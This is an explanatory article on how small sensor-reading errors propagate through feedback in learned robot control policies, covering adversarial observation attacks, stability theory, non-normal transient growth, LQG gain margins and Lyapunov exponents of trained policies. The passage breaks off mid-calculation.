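# How small sensing errors grow through feedback in learned control policies

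## What is a learned control policy, and how can its sensor readings mislead it?

A controller is a rule for choosing the actions of a machine or simulated body so that it does what its designers want. In a learned control policy, the rule is a function, now almost always a neural network, and training sets the parameters that an engineer would once have derived from equations. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions, usually in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts it to favor actions that earned more reward. In imitation learning, the algorithm fits the policy to recorded demonstrations, for example of a person steering a robot arm. The trained policy takes in sensor readings and outputs an action many times a second. A wrong reading can produce a wrong action, which moves the machine somewhere it would not otherwise have been, and the next reading is taken from there.

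### The control loop

*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (Poddar, McCrory and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to keep the Unitree H1-2, a commercial humanoid robot, on its feet. At each moment the robot has a *state*, the true positions and speeds of all its parts. The policy receives an *observation*, or reading, instead of the state: how fast the body is turning, which way gravity points relative to it, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the policy's own previous action. The observation leaves out the position and speed of the centre of mass, which matter a great deal for balance, because a falling robot has no reliable way to estimate them.

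The network computes an *action* from the observation, here a target position for every joint, and simple motor controllers turn the targets into torques. The body moves, the state changes, and the sensors produce a new observation. This cycle repeats 50 times a second on the real robot.

Control engineers call this arrangement a *closed loop*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes its opposite, open-loop control, in which the machine runs through a fixed sequence of actions whatever its state. An *open-loop test* of a policy is related but different. The tester feeds the policy recorded states and checks the actions it outputs without carrying them out, so the humanoid's policy can be tested this way without the robot moving.

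The standard mathematical description of the loop is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Where the sensors reveal only part of the state, as on the humanoid, theorists add a set of observations and a probability for each, and call the result a *partially observable* MDP. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, uses this more general version. Much of the work on simulated tasks uses the simpler MDP and gives the policy the full state, so the observation matches the state until somebody corrupts the observation.

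The reward scores each step. In *ADAPT*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train a walking policy for a different humanoid. Their reward includes a term for an upright torso, $\exp(-\|g_{xy}\|^2/0.2)$, where $g_{xy}$ is the sideways part of a unit vector along gravity, measured in the robot's own frame. An upright robot earns 1 per step from this term, a robot leaning ten degrees earns about 0.86, and one leaning thirty degrees earns about 0.29. In the formal problem, the reward depends on the true state, so a false reading lowers it only when the action that follows makes the robot lean.

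Adding up the rewards over an episode gives the *return*,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Poddar and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.99$. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about 61% of its face value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. This matters when somebody wants to know how much harm a bad reading did. A fall ten seconds later all but vanishes from the discounted return, while in a plain sum it counts in full. Training usually works with the discounted version, but published evaluations often give the plain sum, as do Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*.

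### Noise, offsets and adversaries

Sensing errors differ in size, but for a machine in a loop their pattern over time matters at least as much.

*Independent noise* is a fresh random draw at every step, with an average of zero. Designers often add it during training. Poddar and colleagues perturb the joint angles by up to 0.1 radians (nearly six degrees) and the turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second, so that the policy learns to work with imperfect sensors. Some draws are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. If each reading of a fixed angle has a typical error of 0.01 radians, the average of a hundred readings has a typical error of only 0.001 radians.

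Averaging does not remove a *persistent offset*. If a joint sensor always reads 0.01 radians too high, the average of a hundred readings is also 0.01 radians too high. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists misaligned coordinate frames and errors in the camera's parameters as causes of such offsets. It tests zero-mean noise separately from the same noise with a constant shift that lasts the whole episode. For a walking robot, *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) adds one fixed value to the position readings of all joints. Lyu and colleagues also randomise the bias of the joint sensors separately.

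Real sensors often fall between these two cases. An inertial measurement unit, which senses a robot's rotation and acceleration, makes errors that resemble those from a moment earlier. *HuB* (2025), on humanoid balance, criticises the habit of modelling these errors as independent uniform noise. An estimate of the robot's position in the room can also drift, as its error builds up over time. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), about a dancing humanoid, includes this kind of drift in the training noise.

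An *adversarial perturbation* is an error that a person or an algorithm chooses in order to do harm. It can depend on the current state and push every number in the reading in the most damaging direction. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises this as the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP, in which an adversary alters what the agent observes but not the true state. The paper also uses the adversary to represent the worst measurement error that could occur, even if nobody is attacking the robot, and this is probably its more common use in engineering. A policy that withstands every perturbation up to some size also withstands any noise or offset of that size. But a policy that withstands random errors may still fail against adversarial ones of the same size, since random errors may almost never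 produce the harmful combination.

### A false reading is not a push

A robot can also lose its balance because someone shoves it. A shove changes the robot's speed directly, which a reading error cannot do. In training, Poddar and colleagues apply forces of 50 to 300 newtons to the torso for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and they list these pushes separately from the observation noise. The strongest and longest push would change the speed of a 60-kilogram body by one metre per second.

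The difference is easy to see in symbols. Write $f$ for the physics, $\pi$ for the policy and $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, and suppose for simplicity that the policy normally observes the full state. A push $\eta_t$ and a reading error $\delta_t$ then enter in different places:

$$\text{push: } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)) + \eta_t \qquad\quad \text{false reading: } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t + \delta_t)).$$

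A reading error affects the robot's body only through the policy's action, so the harm it can do in one step is limited to what the robot's own motors can do. A policy that ignored its sensors would therefore be immune to false readings, though it would fall over for other reasons. A false reading makes the policy correct a lean that does not exist, whereas after a push, accurate sensors register the new lean and give the policy correct information for recovering.

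A sensor error and a real change can look identical to the policy at first. In the simulated robot-arm experiments of *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), one condition shifts the reported position of an object by a constant amount and another really moves the object. Suppose the shift is two centimetres in both cases and the policy follows the reading. The arm makes the same movement each time, but the gripper reaches the object only if the object really moved. If only the reading shifted, the gripper ends up two centimetres to the side.

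### Measuring the size of an error

Any claim about robustness must specify a limit on the errors it covers. This limit is called the *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$. Because an error can change many numbers in a reading, setting the limit requires a way to express the error's size as one number. Suppose an error changes three numbers in a reading by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. Its *l-infinity norm* is the size of the largest change in any single number, here 0.04. Its *l2 norm* is its straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2 + 0^2} = 0.05$.

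The choice of norm hardly matters when the state has three numbers, but it becomes important when the state has hundreds. An l-infinity budget allows every number to be wrong by $\epsilon$ at the same time, so the l2 length of the largest permitted error grows with the square root of the count. Zhang and colleagues use a simulated humanoid with a state of 376 numbers and a budget of 0.075, which permits an error with an l2 length of about 1.45.

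The size of the error that $\epsilon$ allows also depends on its units. Zhang and colleagues apply the budget after rescaling the numbers in the state, whereas Fan and colleagues apply it to the raw sensor values. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 may be a much larger error in one paper than in the other, so the two papers' values are not directly comparable.

Budgets also differ in how they treat time. Most of them apply afresh at each step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set one l2 budget $B$ for the whole episode:

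$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B .$$

With $B = 1$, an attacker could add an error of 0.1 at each of a hundred steps, or use the entire budget on one step.

### Adversarial examples, where the error ends at once

The study of harmful perturbations began with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could get past a filter by adding innocent words to an email, and about ten years later others found a similar weakness in deep networks that label images. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks the same to a human.

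Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trace the effect to simple addition. Consider a unit that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For 10,000 inputs with $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the sum rises by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are all about equally large they typically shift the sum by only 0.01. So the attacker's changes do a hundred times as much as noise while no single input moves any further. To apply the idea to a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient of the training loss $J$ (how fast the loss rises as each input changes) and keep only its sign:

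$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's weights. This is the *fast gradient sign method*, and attackers can use the same recipe on a policy by replacing the loss with some measure of how bad the action is.

When an image classifier mislabels a picture of a panda, the next picture it receives is the same one it would have received if the label had been right. Its total error over a thousand pictures is therefore just the number of wrong labels.

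### What changes when the output moves the next input

In control, the next input depends on the last action. This violates the common assumption in statistical learning that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

Suppose the humanoid is standing upright, but a single false reading indicates a forward lean of three degrees. The policy responds as it would to a real lean and shifts the body backward, so the robot now leans slightly backward. Even if the next reading is accurate, it measures a lean that the earlier error caused. The body and the policy together determine whether that lean dies out over the following steps or grows until the robot falls, so inspecting the first action alone can't show which will happen.

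Robustness can therefore describe a single decision or a whole trajectory. A decision is robust if no perturbation within the budget changes the action, or changes it by much. A trajectory is robust if the robot stays on its feet, or keeps most of its return, over the whole episode. In the video game Pong, as Kumar and colleagues note, the paddle's movements matter far more when the ball is close and approaching than when it is moving away. An attacker can therefore change many actions without making the player lose a point, or make it lose one by changing a few at the right moment. The feedback loop also helps the attacker, who can watch how the policy responded to earlier perturbations before choosing the next one.

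### What an attacker may know

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including how it was trained. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. *Gray-box* attacks lie in between. Few real attackers would have white-box access, but white-box attacks are still worth studying because, as NIST points out, they test a system against the worst case.

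The weights of a control policy are the most useful thing for an attacker to know, because the attacker can use them to compute the gradient of the action with respect to each number in the reading. Some attacks also need the *critic*, a second network that estimates future return during training. An attacker who has neither can build a substitute policy. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the two usual methods, which are to train a new policy in the original environment or to imitate the victim from recorded pairs of observations and actions. The attacker then computes perturbations on the substitute and relies on them to work against the real policy too.

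Fan and colleagues assume even less. Their attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching task environment, but never queries the victim policy. From these it learns a substitute policy, a model that predicts the next observation, and a score for how far an observation departs from the safe recordings. At each control step, the attacker takes 25 small gradient steps through these three models to compute a false reading, which it delivers to the victim. The attack is "black box" only in the sense that the attacker does not know the policy. The attacker must still be able to read the true observation and overwrite it before the policy receives it.

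### The simulated tasks

Most experiments on these questions take place in a few standard simulated settings.

- **Atari games:** In games such as Pong and Freeway, the policy receives the pixels of the screen and picks one of a few joystick moves, and Zhang and colleagues allow each pixel to change by 1/255, a single level of brightness.
- **MuJoCo locomotion:** MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which policies drive the joints of figures such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the Humanoid.
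- **DeepMind Control Suite:** This collection of tasks also runs on MuJoCo and includes a running Half-Cheetah and a pole that the policy must balance on a cart; Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, offer most of it as entry-level problems.
- **Robot manipulation:** A simulated arm or hand must grasp, turn or place an object, and the policy works either from a camera image or from a numerical estimate of where the object is.

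## When does a small reading error fade, and when does it grow?

A humanoid that leans backward because of one false reading will either recover or fall. If the physics and the policy are both linear, a short calculation shows which. Vernade and colleagues write such a system as $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$, with the target at $s = 0$. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves when the policy does nothing, and $B$ describes what the actions add. A linear policy $a_t = K s_t$ turns this into $s_{t+1} = (A + BK)s_t$. With a reading error $\delta_t$, the action becomes $K(s_t + \delta_t)$, and multiplying out gives

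$$s_{t+1} = (A + BK)\,s_t + BK\,\delta_t .$$

The last term is the immediate damage: $K$ turns the error into a wrong action, and $B$ turns the wrong action into a displacement. After that, the matrix $A + BK$ acts on the displacement at every step. For a system that starts on target, the errors add up to

$$s_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} (A+BK)^{t-1-j}\, BK\,\delta_j .$$

Lowering the policy's sensitivity $K$ makes each wrong action smaller, but it also changes $A + BK$, which brings the system back to its target. An open-loop test measures only how much the action changes, so it gives information about $K$ but not about $A + BK$.

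Robots and neural networks are not linear, but small deviations from a trajectory still approximately follow the same equation, with derivatives of the physics in place of $A$ and $B$ and the derivative of the policy in place of $K$. These matrices change from step to step.

### A one-dimensional example

Take a system with a single number as its state, $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$. Left alone, any deviation grows by 20% per step, much as a balanced pole tips over faster the further it leans. The policy pushes back in proportion to its reading, and the reading has a constant offset $d$, so $u_t = -k(x_t + d)$. Then

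$$x_{t+1} = (1.2 - k)\,x_t - kd .$$

The state settles if the multiplier $1.2 - k$ is between −1 and 1, so $k$ must be between 0.2 and 2.2. Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t$ gives the resting point, $x = -kd/(k - 0.2)$. For $k = 0.5$ the state settles $1.67d$ away from the target, and for $k = 0.25$ it settles $5d$ away. For $k = 0.15$ the multiplier is 1.05 and the state diverges.

The offset changes the first action by $0.5d$, $0.25d$ and $0.15d$ respectively. The policy with $k = 0.15$ reacts least to the offset but ends up furthest off, because it also reacts too weakly to real deviations to keep the system stable. Any real disturbance would also have made the system diverge. Training an imitation policy on noisy readings can lower $k$, because a policy fitted to noisy inputs relies on them less.

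A short test can fail to reveal how much the error will grow. Five steps after starting at the target, the weakest policy ($k = 0.15$) looks best, with a deviation of $0.83d$, compared with $1.13d$ for $k = 0.25$ and $1.39d$ for $k = 0.5$. After fifty steps, the weakest policy has the largest deviation, $31d$, compared with $4.6d$ for $k = 0.25$ and $1.67d$ for $k = 0.5$.

The table gives the long-run deviation from the target under a constant offset, independent noise of typical size $d$, and the worst sequence of errors no larger than $d$.

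| $k$ | Multiplier | Constant offset | Independent noise (typical deviation) | Worst sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.05 | diverges | diverges | diverges |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | $5d$ | $0.80d$ | $5d$ |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | $1.67d$ | $0.70d$ | $1.67d$ |
| 1.2 | 0 | $1.2d$ | $1.2d$ | $1.2d$ |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | $1.11d$ | $3.33d$ | $10d$ |

With $k = 2$ the policy overcorrects, so the deviation changes sign at every step. A constant offset has little effect, but an error that also changes sign at every step adds to the deviation each time, until the deviation reaches $10d$. No single value of $k$ is best for every type of error. Noise has the least effect when $k$ is about 0.37, the worst sequence of errors has the least effect when $k$ is 1.2, and a constant offset has the least effect at the largest $k$ that keeps the loop stable.

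The same arithmetic applies to learned observers, which estimate the state from sensor readings. In *Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* (2026), each step shrinks the existing error by at least a fraction $\mu$, so a disturbance that recurs at every step can build up to at most $1/\mu$ times its size. In the example above with $k = 0.5$, $\mu$ is 0.3 and each step injects $0.5d$, which again gives $1.67d$. According to the paper, raising the observer's correction gain can restore the shrinkage, but it also raises the bound on the measurement noise that enters at each step. If the shrinkage holds only within a distance $r$ of the true state, the guarantee also requires that the disturbance per step not exceed $\mu r$.

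### Growth inside a stable loop

When the state has several components, the multiplier becomes the matrix $M = A + BK$. Its *eigenvectors* are the directions that $M$ stretches or shrinks without turning them, and its *eigenvalues* are the factors by which it does so. The largest eigenvalue in absolute size is the *spectral radius*. If it is below 1, every deviation eventually fades, and its logarithm is the loop's Lyapunov exponent, a quantity that researchers have also estimated for trained policies. But a deviation can grow a great deal before it fades. Consider

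$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^t & 5t \cdot 0.9^{t-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^t \end{pmatrix}.$$

An error can grow before it fades, even though both eigenvalues are 0.9. Suppose a false reading displaces the second component by 1. That displacement shrinks by a tenth per step, but at every step it also adds five times its current value to the first component. The first component is 5 after one step and peaks at about 19.4 after nine or ten. The deviation does not fall below its original size until step 55. If the same unit displacement recurs at every step, as with a persistent offset, the first component settles at 500. Without the coupling of 5, neither component would settle above 10.

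A deviation can grow temporarily even when the eigenvalues are distinct. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, work through a family of matrices with eigenvalues 0.97 and 0.75 and an adjustable coupling between the components. With a coupling entry of 2.2, the eigenvectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-10, 1)$, which point in almost opposite directions. A unit displacement $(0, 1)$ is ten times the first plus the second, so it is the sum of two long vectors that nearly cancel. After nine steps, the first has kept 76% of its length and the second 8%, so they no longer cancel and the deviation has grown from 1 to about 6.9. Matrices whose eigenvectors do not meet at right angles are called *non-normal*, and this temporary increase is called *transient growth*.

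A reading error causes transient growth only if it displaces the state in a direction that the loop amplifies. The matrix $BK$ determines the directions in which an error can displace the state. Random noise will usually have some component along an amplified direction, and an attacker who knows the loop can choose errors that target one.

In a purely linear loop, the growth always ends. In a nonlinear loop, it may carry the state to where the linear approximation fails. *Failure of linear control in noisy coupled map lattices* (Egolf and Socolar, 1997) showed this with a ring of sites that each follow the logistic map, a simple nonlinear equation, and influence their neighbours. Without control, the state in which all sites hold the same value is unstable. The controller observed every site but could act at only two neighbouring ones, so a disturbance on the far side grew for several steps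 before any correction reached it. The noise pushed the state directly, but deviations caused by false readings pass through the same matrix. The controlled system amplified the noise 412-fold in one ring of ten sites, where the spectral radius was 0.80, and 679 million-fold in one ring of twenty, where it was 0.89.

Egolf and Socolar then treated the nonlinear terms as a second source of noise, which grows with the square of the deviation. They found that control should hold only if the noise is smaller than $1/(2\mu\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the amplification factor and $\mu$ here is a parameter of the equations. For the ring with 412-fold amplification, whose states range between 0 and 1, the limit is less than one part in a million. Simulations of the full nonlinear system matched the predicted limits well.

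### Wu's source and amplifier

Wu (2026), in *Input-Side Variance Suppression under Non-Normal Transient Amplification in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning*, applies this idea to learned controllers. Explanations of why they behave erratically usually concentrate on the *source* of the disturbance, such as noisy or jerky actions. Wu adds the *amplifier*, the closed-loop matrix that acts on the disturbance afterward. If $W$ is the covariance of the disturbance (its variances, together with how its components vary jointly) and $G$ the matrix through which it enters, the covariance of the state in the long run is

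$$\Sigma = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} M^k\, G W G^{\top} (M^k)^{\top} .$$

The source determines $W$, and the amplifier determines the powers of $M$. Wu measures the amplifier by its *peak gain*, the largest factor by which any power of $M$ can enlarge a deviation. For the two-by-two matrix with eigenvalues of 0.9, the peak gain is 19.4.

Wu varied only the loop's amplification by tilting a matrix's eigenvectors closer together across 21 settings, with the same eigenvalues (spectral radius 0.93) and the same noise in each. The peak gain and the total variance of the state both rose throughout. Their correlations with a standard measure of how close the eigenvectors are to parallel were 0.996 and 0.970, respectively. The formula for a linear system already implies that geometry matters, so the experiment is more an illustration than a discovery. It shows that two loops with identical eigenvalues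 and noise can differ widely in how far their states stray.

In another experiment, Wu kept a strongly non-normal matrix fixed and changed only the action noise, smoothing it by mixing each new command with the previous one. The variance of the applied actions fell by 92%, from 0.0399 to 0.00317, but the total variance of the state fell by only 21.8%, from 15.85 to 12.39. The average peak deviation dropped from 7.42 to 5.56, while the peak gain stayed at 5.55 because the matrix was unchanged.

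Non-normality is probably not the main reason for the gap between 92% and 21.8%. Smoothing removes fast fluctuations but leaves slow ones, which accumulate in a loop with a spectral radius near 1. A one-dimensional loop cannot be non-normal, yet with a multiplier of 0.93 and the same smoothing, its action variance would fall by 92% and its state variance by only about 31%. The reported 92% doesn't match Wu's formula, which gives the new command a weight of 85% and would remove only about a quarter of the variance of independent noise. It fits a filter that gives that weight to the *previous* command. With either weighting, low action variance is weak evidence of low state variance.

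Wu tested smoothing on a nonlinear system, a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The four test conditions included a heavy payload and a wrongly modelled one. At the three noise levels, smoothing cut the action variance by 49%, 76% and 88%, and the state variance by 4%, 15% and 37%. At the highest noise level, the reduction in state variance ranged from 23% with the wrongly modelled payload to 53% in ordinary hover.

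Wu describes the quadrotor result as consistent with the mechanism, not as proof that non-normality caused the variance. The letter tests only one filter setting and doesn't compare the filter with other methods for smoothing actions. The noise entered at the actions, whereas a reading error first passes through the policy. The first two experiments use purpose-built matrices, so they don't show how non-normal the loops of trained policies usually are.

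### A bound for nonlinear loops

Eigenvalues describe a nonlinear loop only near one point. For larger deviations, control theorists use *input-to-state stability*, which Sontag introduced in 1989. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give a version for systems that move in discrete steps. For a reading error $\delta$ and a target at zero, it requires

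$$\|s_t\| \;\le\; \beta(\|s_0\|, t) \;+\; g\Big(\sup_{j<t}\|\delta_j\|\Big)$$

for every starting state and every bounded sequence of errors. The function $\beta$ grows with the initial deviation and fades to zero over time. The function $g$, called the *gain*, is zero when there is no error and increases with the largest error so far. In words, the effect of a bad start wears off, and bounded errors cause a bounded deviation.

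In the one-dimensional example with $k = 0.5$, these functions are $\beta = 0.7^t |x_0|$ and $g = 1.67$ times the largest error. The two-by-two matrix also satisfies the definition, but its $\beta$ has to allow for a 19-fold rise before the decay, and its gain can reach the hundreds. Input-to-state stability therefore does not rule out large growth, and the sizes of $\beta$ and $g$ matter more in practice than their existence.

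A linear loop that is stable without errors is always input-to-state stable. A nonlinear loop may not be. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, gives the continuous-time pair

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_2 x_1^2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 .$$

Each part returns to zero on its own. We can think of $x_2$ as an error that dies away whatever $x_1$ does. But if the product of the starting values is more than 2, $x_1$ reaches infinity in finite time. Starting from $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, this takes about 0.35 time units, and by then $x_2$ has lost only 30% of its value.

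To prove input-to-state stability, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function* $V$, a measure of energy or distance from the target that satisfies

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \le -\alpha(\|s_t\|) + \kappa(\|\delta_t\|),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are increasing functions. Far from the target the first term outweighs the second, so $V$ must fall. Close to the target an error can push it up again. Finding such a function for a neural network policy is hard, and ordinary training does not provide one. Schoellig and colleagues list the intrinsic guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the physics, as "none".

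### When the error depends on the state

So far the errors have had a fixed maximum size, but they often grow with the deviation. For example, a camera may estimate an object's position less accurately as the robot tilts away from it. The sensing error then changes the robot's state in a way that makes later sensing errors larger.

The *small-gain condition* says when such a double dependence is safe. Suppose one system responds to the other with gain $g_{12}$, and the other responds with gain $g_{21}$. If both are input-to-state stable, the combination is too, provided that

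$$g_{12}\big(g_{21}(r)\big) < r \quad \text{for all } r > 0,$$

with a little room to spare. For linear gains, the product of the two must be less than 1. A disturbance that travels once around the loop then comes back smaller than it started. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, proved the condition for nonlinear systems of this type.

In the earlier one-dimensional example with $k = 0.5$, the gain is 1.67. If the reading error is at most $c|x| + d$, where $c|x|$ is proportional to the deviation and $d$ is fixed, the condition requires $1.67c < 1$, so $c$ must be below 0.6. At $c = 0.3$ the long-run deviation can reach $3.3d$, twice as much as without the proportional part, and at $c = 0.5$ it can reach $10d$. With $k = 0.25$ the gain is 5, and $c$ must stay below 0.2.

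These limits are exact for the worst case, in which the sensor under-reports the deviation. A sensor that over-reports it by 70% breaks the condition for $k = 0.5$, but the loop stays stable and converges faster because the policy corrects more strongly. The small-gain condition depends only on the size of an error, not its direction, so a system that fails it may still be stable.

A similar approach works for old readings. Mironchenko describes a controller that keeps using its last measurement and treats the difference between that measurement and the present state as a reading error. The controller takes a new measurement whenever this error becomes too large relative to the state. The state still converges to the target, even though nearly every action is based on an outdated measurement.

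### Optimal control without neural networks

A sensor with a scale error reports $m$ times the true value. In the one-dimensional example, this replaces $k$ with $mk$. With $k = 0.5$, the loop stays stable for any $m$ between 0.4 and 4.4, a range engineers call the *gain margin*.

In the 1970s, control theorists knew that a standard optimal controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, has a generous gain margin if it can observe the whole state accurately. When the controller has to estimate the state from noisy, partial measurements, the problem is called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. The optimal solution combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from past readings and actions, with a linear policy that acts on the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this solution has no guaranteed margins.

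Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v,$$

where $w$ disturbs the state and $v$ is sensor noise. Let $q$ be the penalty on deviations of the state and $W$ the strength of $w$. The optimal policy has gain $a = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}$ and the filter has gain $b = 2 + \sqrt{4 + W}$. If the action's true effect is $m$ times what the design assumed, stability requires at least

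$$1 - \frac{a + b - 4}{2ab} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{ab} .$$

As $q$ and $W$ increase, both limits approach 1. A blog post that works through the algebra, *no gain margins lqg* (2017), takes $a = b = 10{,}000$ and finds that an error in $m$ of one part in a million makes the loop unstable. With accurate readings of both state variables, the corresponding policy would tolerate any $m$ above 0.0004. The difference arises because the filter predicts the effect of each action using the assumed value of $m$. A small error in that value makes the estimate slightly wrong, and the policy multiplies the estimation error by a very large gain. Because this loop has only one sensor and one actuator, a scale error of $m$ in the sensor has the same effect on stability.

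Reinforcement learning can arrive at the same fragile solutions. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, converted Doyle's example to steps of 0.1 seconds. The optimal controller was stable only for $m$ between 0.9802 and 1.0007. They then searched for a policy with four adjustable numbers by following the gradient of the expected reward from 30,000 random starting points. They computed the gradient exactly, whereas a practical algorithm would estimate it from simulations. The best policy came within 8.3% of the optimal cost, but its gain margin ran from 0.9633 to 1.0109, so a sensor that reads 1.1% too high would make the system unstable.

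In Doyle's example, the margin shrinks further as the random disturbance grows, so adding more disturbance during training may not help. Such noise enters from outside the loop and doesn't reproduce the effect of a scale error, which changes the loop itself. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the actions by a random factor during training, which widened the margin but lowered the reward.

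## Do trained policies really amplify small errors?

To measure how fast errors grow when a trained policy drives a simulated walker, researchers can run the simulator from two almost identical states and track the distance between the trajectories. They can do this even though nobody can write the closed-loop matrix as a simple formula.

### The Lyapunov exponent

The *maximal Lyapunov exponent*, written $\lambda_1$, is the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference between two states grows in the long run. If the two trajectories are a distance $D_0$ apart at the start and $D_t$ apart after $t$ steps, then

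$$\lambda_1 \approx \frac{\ln D_t - \ln D_0}{t} .$$

The approximation becomes exact when $D_0$ first shrinks toward zero and $t$ then grows without limit.

With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ the difference grows by about 10.5% per step, and with $\lambda_1 = -0.1$ it shrinks by about 9.5%.

A state made of $n$ numbers has $n$ exponents. The loop stretches a tiny ball of starting states in some directions and squeezes it in others, and each exponent is the rate for one direction. The sum of the exponents is the rate at which the ball's volume changes.

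Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify a loop by the signs of these two quantities. If the maximal exponent is negative, nearby trajectories converge and the loop is stable. If the maximal exponent and the sum are both positive, the loop is unstable. If the maximal exponent is positive but the sum is negative, they call the loop *chaotic*, meaning that nearby trajectories separate but keep moving within the same limited region. Chaos therefore requires the trajectories to stay bounded, which the signs alone don't guarantee. For example, a system that grows by 5% per step in one direction and halves in another has the same signs, but its state grows without limit.

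Their measurement follows a method that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980:

1. Start the simulated system in one of the task's usual starting states.
2. For each number in the state, make a copy of the system and shift that number by $10^{-4}$. A walker's state has 18 numbers, so it needs 18 copies.
3. Let the policy control the original and every copy for ten steps, with exact readings throughout.
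4. Record how much each displacement has grown or shrunk. Then make the displacements perpendicular to one another again and reset their lengths to $10^{-4}$.
5. Continue until 1,000 steps have passed. The average logarithm of the growth per step gives one exponent for each displacement.

The resets keep the displacements small. At an exponent of 0.16, a displacement grows fivefold in ten steps, so without resets it would soon be as large as the walker's whole range of motion and stop growing. The resets also make the displacements perpendicular to each other again. Otherwise, all 18 would gradually turn toward the fastest-growing direction and give the same exponent.

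### Stable poles and chaotic walkers

Young and Pugeault tested three algorithms on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn from stored experience without modelling the physics. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on trajectories that the model predicts. For each algorithm and task they trained three policies and measured each one from 20 starting states.

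In three simple tasks (moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it), SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 produced small positive ones, between 0.015 and 0.033. All three algorithms produced chaotic loops in the other four tasks (making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah run).

When the controller took no action, the maximal exponent was zero in every task. Young and Pugeault conclude that the policies themselves affect the stability of the system. This is right, but the comparison is weak for the walker. It presumably collapses and lies still when nothing drives its joints, so its zero exponent doesn't show that it could stay upright and walk without chaos.

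They say that, to their knowledge, their work is the first to use the full set of exponents to measure chaos in trained neural policies for continuous control. A year earlier, Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023) made a related measurement in *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. They computed exponents over a fixed period for vehicles that a learned or optimising controller steers through a simulated current.

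Dreamer V3's exponent on Walker Walk was 0.1614. An error of $10^{-4}$ then reaches a size of about 1 after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/10^{-4})}{0.1614} = \frac{9.21}{0.1614} \approx 57 \text{ steps},$$

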